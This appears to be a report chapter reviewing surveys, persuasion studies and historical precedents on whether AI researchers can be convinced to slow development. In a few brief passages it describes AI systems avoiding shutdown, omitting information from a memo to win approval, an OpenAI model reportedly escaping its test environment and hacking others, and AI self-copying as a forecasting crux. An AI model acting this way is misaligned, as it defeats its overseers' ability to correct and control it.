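In the 2023 survey, 1,321 people answered the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, and their mean answer was the 16.2% shown above. Another question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The direct question also counts permanent disempowerment, which may explain part of the gap. But many people would call that extremely bad too, and having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have led respondents to give less to the worst one.

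The finding that a large minority of respondents see a substantial danger is more robust than any average, because the share of worried researchers varies less. According to the paper's figures, as quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question, and 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes.

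Questions about timing show a much larger effect. In the 2024 round, the typical respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but an even chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. The two events sound almost identical, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Campaigners can cite the earlier date as evidence that researchers expect the danger soon, while opponents can cite the later one to dispute this.

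Researchers may also assign a risk a high probability without thinking about it much. Portfolio describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many researchers may therefore need no proof that the risk exists, but a campaign would have to make an abstract 10% chance matter more to them than the problems they already worry about.

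### Who answers

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, so their views are unknown. Researchers who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. The opposite bias is also possible, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

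Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's extinction question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' 2023 average. Changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but the most obvious explanation is that people who attend an event on AI risk already worry about it.

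Survey teams try to detect such bias by comparing people who reply with people who don't. Grace's team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the 2019 survey, reports that 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. These checks suggest little bias by gender or place of work, but they can't rule out bias by opinion of AI risk, which matters most here, because survey teams don't know what non-respondents think.

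Across the three versions of the extinction question in the 2024 round, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave an answer of at least 10%. That means at least about 760 published AI researchers take the risk this seriously, even if everyone who didn't respond thinks there is no danger. They are a small part of the field, but too many to dismiss as a fringe.

### Do sceptics know the argument?

Researchers might oppose slowing down because they have never properly heard the case for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined this with a survey of 111 people who had published in AI, worked in it or studied it at graduate level, two-thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading conference, and estimates that 10% responded.

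Of this group, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" commits a respondent to nothing, and a campaigner can infer very little from it about who would support a pause.

Many respondents did not know the standard arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the name for the point made earlier that an AI system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. (The paper's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

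Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they knew more of the safety literature. These are correlations, and many individuals may hold some beliefs from each cluster.

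Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Only 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because worried people are more likely to read the literature. And the sample included a handful of safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program that funded the study, who know these terms from their work.

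Field also tested this more directly by giving each participant one of four short readings at random. One was Bill Joy's essay on relinquishment, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the readings produced a statistically significant change in beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that one good article would persuade most sceptics.

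### Researchers who accept the danger and keep working

Surveys of published authors probably miss many of the people who matter most. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample contained too few employees of frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and found the participants through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative and includes too many members of safety teams. The interviews can't show how common any view is inside the companies, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that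 everyone who understood the danger would stop.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

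Other researchers have made choices like Nanda's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, warned in September 2026 of a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk.

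A safety researcher can consistently believe that AI poses an existential risk and keep working at a company that builds it. Suppose she thinks her work removes one thousandth of whatever risk there is. If she puts the risk at 1%, staying lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. If a campaigner convinces her that the risk is really 50%, staying lowers it by 0.05 points, fifty times as much, so she has a stronger reason to stay. To persuade her to leave, the campaigner would need a different argument, such as that her safety work doesn't help, or that it mainly helps her employer sell more powerful models.

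Engineers who make the models more capable can't give that reason so easily. Their departure would slow AI most directly, but Palisade's interviews reveal less about them. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives three common reasons why people who fear AI keep building it.

Some think the benefits are worth the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going very badly at 10–25%, but also hopes AI will end poverty and disease. This is a better argument against giving up AI altogether than against delaying it, because a delay would only postpone the benefits, although some people whom faster progress might have saved would die in the meantime.

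Others say that nobody can learn to make a dangerous system safe without building it. This idea underlies OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing each model and fixing its problems in the next. Someone who believes this may agree with every warning about superintelligence and still think a pause would lose research time.

The third reason is the arms race argument. People who hold this view might welcome a slowdown that bound everyone, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI employees signed a letter calling for one. Geoffrey Irving, another of Palisade's interviewees, thinks companies rely too heavily on this argument. Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, told Reuters that companies could stop on their own. In a podcast interview written up by Tom Reed, he said that agreement among fewer than ten people might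 be enough for a slowdown, much as Grace had guessed, but that the heads of the companies don't want to hear the case for acting alone.

Curiosity may matter too, though few people would give it as their reason in a survey. Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* cites a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist, even for people who worry about where it leads.

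Outsiders also can't easily check the reasons researchers give. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of what she said, because the company pays her. A large salary gives a researcher a strong incentive to believe that her work makes the world safer. An interviewer could test a researcher's sincerity by asking her now what evidence would make her resign, and then seeing what she does if that evidence appears.

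## Studies that tried to change people's minds

If many sceptical researchers have never properly heard the case for AI risk, someone could explain it to them. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did this in conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and Gates found the other five through recommendations. Gates published 11 of the conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Gates had contacted those 11 participants by cold email and paid them for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes.

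Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. The "alignment argument" was that nobody knows how to translate human wishes fully into mathematics, so such a system would not pursue exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous. The "shutdown argument" was that the system would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it had to win approval with a one-page memo, for example, it could leave out whatever might make people refuse.

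For each argument, 55 of the 97 people agreed at some point in the conversation. But their opinions were not very firm, since at least 18 of them both accepted and rejected the alignment argument within the same call.

Some of those who rejected the alignment argument expected the problem to disappear as AI development ran its normal course, or expected testing to catch it before release. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Those who rejected the shutdown argument usually replied that nobody would design a goal with that side effect, or that human overseers would step in. About a fifth of the researchers thought AGI would never arrive, which left them little reason to care about either argument. But nine of the 30 people who said this at any point also estimated when it would arrive.

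At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers some yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

Those are high figures for one conversation, but Gates had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these people would have changed their views or their work anyway. They were also answering a friendly interviewer. A "lasting effect" could be in either direction, so someone who came away more confident that AI is safe could also answer yes. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest.

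Interviewees' stated plans did not predict what they did. Of the 13 who had expressed interest in working on alignment, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. This could easily be chance, since even if each person had a 15% chance of reporting one, all 11 would report nothing about one time in six. The 12 people who did act had all either turned down the idea of working on alignment or given no answer about it.

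The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that such conversations could slow AI. Gates asked about doing alignment research, not about leaving a job or delaying an AI system, and a "new action" could be as small as reading a paper. The interviews also took place about nine months before ChatGPT was released, when only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Most researchers would learn less from a similar conversation today, although the danger may also seem more real to them.

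Gates concluded that changing minds takes more individual effort than young campaigners tend to expect, because established researchers already have a considered view of the world and need a real dialogue to revise it. Gates compared persuasion to therapy, where the relationship matters as well as the argument, and thought that friendliness, technical knowledge and a Stanford position had helped. If so, a mass mailing of the same arguments would probably do worse.

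### Liking a message and being moved by it

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested reading material, which takes much less effort to deliver than an hour of conversation. They showed introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and asked them to rate how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ranked highest, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by the researcher Sam Bowman. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, ranked lowest. In their comments, participants asked for evidence and for authors from their own field, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear.

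But the winning posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One reader of the results suspected that a typical researcher would enjoy reading Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field of research. Another thought that an uncontroversial text might make people more receptive to the stronger argument a few months later. We can't tell from the ratings who is right, because Gates and Burns didn't ask people whether they had changed their minds.

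A much larger study of the American public has the same gap. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and recruited 1,063 people, who each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

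Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with things that affect their own lives. They recommend building public pressure over jobs and children, hoping this will lead to regulation that also lowers the larger risks.

But the ranking only compares the 18 messages with each other, so it can't show whether any of them works, for example by getting people to contact their representatives. The focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the top-ranked message. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. And a voter alarmed by a campaign about children and chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which would not slow the training of frontier models.

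Some campaigners may try to combine the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then discussing catastrophe. Engagious found that this sequence appealed to both sexes and both political camps. Like the ranking, this is evidence about appeal. It also concerns support for "guardrails", which can include much milder measures than a halt.

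### What changes within an hour

Experiments that question people before and after a message come closer to measuring persuasion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They randomly assigned Americans to different reading packets and analysed 815 responses. Humanlike language made little or no difference. To check that a text could change views at all, they also gave one group a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. In that group, 97 people passed a reading test.

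After reading the warnings, this group thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The factor was 147,324 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both are very strong evidence that opinions changed, but even a modest change can produce an enormous Bayes factor. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. The readers held developers no more responsible for harm than before.

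Although the study was randomised, it tested the warnings only by comparing the warned group's answers before and after reading. The questions on safety testing differed between the two rounds, so their wording may explain part of the shift in those answers. The question about society stayed the same, which makes that result more trustworthy. The people who read neutral texts would have been a natural control group, and anyone could still make that comparison because Hou and colleagues have published their data.

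A separate experiment with 1,200 Americans compared emotional messages about AI risk with a control. A fearful message raised the perceived risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message increased support for regulation most, partly because it made people think that regulation could work. So a campaign for a law may need a more hopeful tone than a campaign for a pause.

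Studies without a comparison group can easily find large shifts in opinion. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Some of them may have realised what the article was meant to do and answered accordingly. A group that read about something else would show how large that effect is.

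The Harvard event in March 2026, whose audience began with unusually high estimates of the risk, has the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin of Harvard and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, reports how the estimates changed. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

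About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability of extinction by choosing one of seven ranges, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so the average rise is equivalent to about a third of respondents moving up one range.

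| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the argument before.) The pattern fits the idea that arguments mainly move people who haven't heard them. But Kestin and Soares call the evidence on experts weak, because only two of the ten experts shifted their views. They suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's objections, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are better at interpreting human goals.

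If the pattern is real, engineers at frontier developers may be hard to persuade, since most have already heard the argument. Campaigns aimed at the public look more promising, but a self-selected audience is a poor guide to how the public would respond. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, which the anonymous survey reduced but did not remove. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the true average change was smaller than the measured one.

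Hou and colleagues took their final measurements in the same session as the message, as did Kestin and Soares. Neither study can show whether the change in people's views would last through a week of ordinary work or lead anyone to switch jobs.

### Eighty hours of argument

An hour may be too short to change someone's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the most thorough tests of longer argument, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 11 people who were deeply concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

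The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, sceptics and concerned participants met in pairs, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk.

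| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Mean of the concerned group | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points and their mean fell, so on balance they hardly moved. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of recent political reactions to AI. GPT-4 had just appeared, and governments were paying more attention than these participants had expected. Only one cited a better understanding of the historical evidence on how often other species died out after humans arose.

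Participants could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both saw around a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

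Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that large changes usually come slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Arguments about AI alone are unlikely to settle this disagreement.

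Evidence might do more, and the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question was whether people's own peers would change their minds, which suggests that persuasion may stall in a field until respected members shift, and may then spread.

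The project was a hard test of persuasion. The institute had picked its sceptics partly because they put the risk below 1% in an earlier tournament. Participants in that tournament had also debated AI, so this choice left out the people whom such debates move most easily. Ordinary researchers might be easier to convince, although the short readings that Field tested had no clear effect on AI experts.

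A campaigner may also not need to change people's probability estimates much. Several sceptics described their own low estimates as worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Someone who reasons this way could support a slowdown without accepting the concerned group's forecast. The project measured forecasts rather than support for a pause, so it doesn't show how many of the sceptics would have supported one.

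### A trial that follows researchers' careers

A more decisive experiment would randomly assign AI researchers to one of two kinds of conversation and see what they work on afterwards. One group would have a conversation like those Gates held, with an explicit case for delaying dangerous systems. The other would talk for just as long, with equally friendly interviewers, about another aspect of AI. The difference between the groups would then come from the argument rather than the attention they received.

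After one and two years, assessors who didn't know which argument each person had heard would record that person's employer, role and research topics. They could take much of this from publications and public career profiles, which are more reliable than asking people whether an interview affected them. Staff of frontier developers publish less, so the assessors would also need to contact them directly. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a relevant change, such as leaving work on more capable models. Otherwise they could search through dozens of outcomes until one looked impressive.

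Suppose 5% of the comparison group would make such a change anyway, and the argument raises this to 10%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²*

or about 432, which makes 864 in total. The table gives totals for other cases.

| Change to detect | Total for an 80% chance of detection | Total for a 90% chance |
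|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 15% | about 280 | about 370 |
| From 5% to 10% | about 860 | about 1,160 |
| From 5% to 7% | about 4,420 | about 5,920 |

If the study lost contact with a fifth of its participants, the middle case would need 1,080 people at the start. A mailing as large as the one for the latest AI Impacts survey, with the same response rate, would provide nearly 2,000 volunteers. That would be enough to detect a doubling but not a rise from 5% to 7%.

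The organisers should recruit first and randomise afterwards. If they randomised the invitations instead and only a tenth of those invited took part, the effect across everyone invited would shrink from five percentage points to half a point. They would then need about 62,000 people, three times as many as AI Impacts emailed.

A researcher who hears the argument may also repeat it to a colleague in the comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams to the same group reduces this problem but requires more people. With teams of ten whose members are slightly alike in their career choices (a correlation of 0.05), the study would need 45% more people, or about 1,250 in total.

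Holding the conversations would take only a small team. Gates held 97 in about five weeks. At that pace, five people could hold the 432 persuasive conversations in the same time, and another five could handle the comparison group.

The assessors should count job moves in every direction, because a convinced researcher might join a frontier developer rather than leave one. If they recorded only whether someone "changed jobs because of AI risk", they would count both moves as successes.

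Even a clear success would have little direct effect on the pace of AI. A rise from 5% to 10% among 432 people means about 22 more career changes. If 80% of the lost labour were replaced, as in the earlier examples, the field would lose the work of roughly four researchers. The result would matter far more if the same conversation worked on the people who decide when a company trains its next model, but there are too few of them for a randomised trial.

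## Cases of scientists who held back in other fields

Nobody has run a trial like that with AI researchers. But scientists in other fields have tried since the 1930s to talk each other out of dangerous work, and some succeeded. These cases show what people gave up, for how long, and how they reacted when a colleague refused, though they can't isolate the effect of an argument as an experiment could.

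### Physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard started thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes his 1935 proposal that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from a patent.

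News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

A chain reaction would work only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February Szilard wrote about this to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he described the letter as merely a precaution and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed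 every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

Hitler's troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller again pressed Fermi not to publish. He considered publication basic to scientific morality but accepted the majority's decision, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels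 Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot refused within about a week. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot's team believed in open science, expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and needed to publish first to win funding for that work. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also thought private copies would reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken American news release had led them to believe the secret was already out. In a letter that month, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of a pact, but that it would have to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

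Szilard had come closer to meeting that condition than Joliot knew. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time. The outcome depended largely on what each side expected the other to do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies that pace themselves, and Fermi's letter had given Joliot good reason to expect a race. Weart adds that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. This supports Baum's advice to use messengers whom developers respect.

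The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In 1940 he withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper in which Turner had unwittingly described the easiest route to a bomb. When Szilard asked Fermi to hide a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, and would therefore suit a reactor, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, then asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and he did. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen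 that they never had enough of.

That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that a committee of physicists screen every paper on fission. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement and more than a year before the United States entered the war. Breit promised authors he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates. The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review* and withheld the details until after the war, according to a review in *Inference* of a history of nuclear secrecy.

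Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Szilard's arguments had hardly changed in that time, but Germany was now defeating France. Szilard's long campaign still mattered, because conversations with him and his friend Eugene Wigner had led Breit to take the problem seriously.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, is more cautious. It concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The physicists hid their results from a rival but continued the work, and many of them went on to help build the bomb.

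### One resignation at Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American bomb project so that Hitler would not be the only one with the weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that this reason disappeared towards the end of 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own project. He left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, calls him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

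Fear of Germany had motivated many of Rotblat's colleagues too. They most often told him that they stayed out of scientific curiosity, to find out whether their predictions would come true. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others thought the project should stop but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

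The first bomb test took place on 16 July 1945, less than seven months after Rotblat sailed. A project of that size could easily replace one physicist, and he had no chance to persuade anyone else, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure is therefore good evidence about the effect of one silent resignation, but not about the effect of a public one. Once he was free to speak, he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss the nuclear threat.

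### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiment.

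Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses. Researchers complied, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with a graded set of precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in June 1976.

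The general pause lasted about seven months, although the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits for longer. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace says that many scientists opposed the moratorium, and that one compared science to going into the jungle, where a tiger might eat you. The eventual rules dealt with practical matters, such as sucking liquids into a tube by mouth.

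This pause was easier than a pause in AI would be because leaders of the field called for it themselves, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and public money paid for most of the research. It also came before the technique attracted much commercial money. Genentech, one of the first companies built on it, did not open until 1976. Grace suspects that a technology is much easier to slow before particular people stand to make a fortune from it within the next year.

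She also says it is unclear whether the experiments were dangerous. Years of later work led to no known disaster, and the National Institutes of Health gradually relaxed the rules. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop promising work because of a risk nobody has observed, but it doesn't show how much risk they avoided.

### Germline editing and one man's breach

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the changes can pass to all later generations. The tool CRISPR made this far easier in the early 2010s. In 2015 leading biologists, including Berg, published calls for restraint. That December an international summit declared it irresponsible to edit embryos intended for pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

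In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Some American researchers had heard about his plans, and he went ahead despite private objections. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. Eighteen scientists from seven countries called in 2019 for a global moratorium on using germline editing to make babies, and later that year a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

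The norm had held for about three years after the summit, and its failure fits the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of scientists had access to CRISPR, and only one with an unusually favourable view of the experiment was needed to break the norm. But the breach didn't lead to a rush of similar experiments, and the punishment probably made the norm clearer. Grace noted in 2022 that very different countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, although such changes might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement prevents them.

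A few breaches of a norm are tolerable when each one affects a few children, but a norm that one person breaks in three years would be far too weak if a single breach could cause a global catastrophe.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the case closest to what campaigners want from AI researchers, because scientists abandoned their own project after others persuaded them it was too dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the opposite.

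Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explain that a mirror cell would be easy to keep free of contamination and might produce drugs that the body can't break down. Adamala also told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool".

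The New York Times reports how they changed their minds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his worries to Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with threats to humanity. Its biosecurity staff brought the people building mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. One of them, Jonathan Jones, said he was slow to take the idea seriously. The group spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that would prove the fear wrong, and did not find it.

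The danger comes from the reversed shape that also makes mirror molecules useful. Immune systems recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect it, most antibiotics would probably fail, and it could feed on nutrients such as glycerol that have no handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells.

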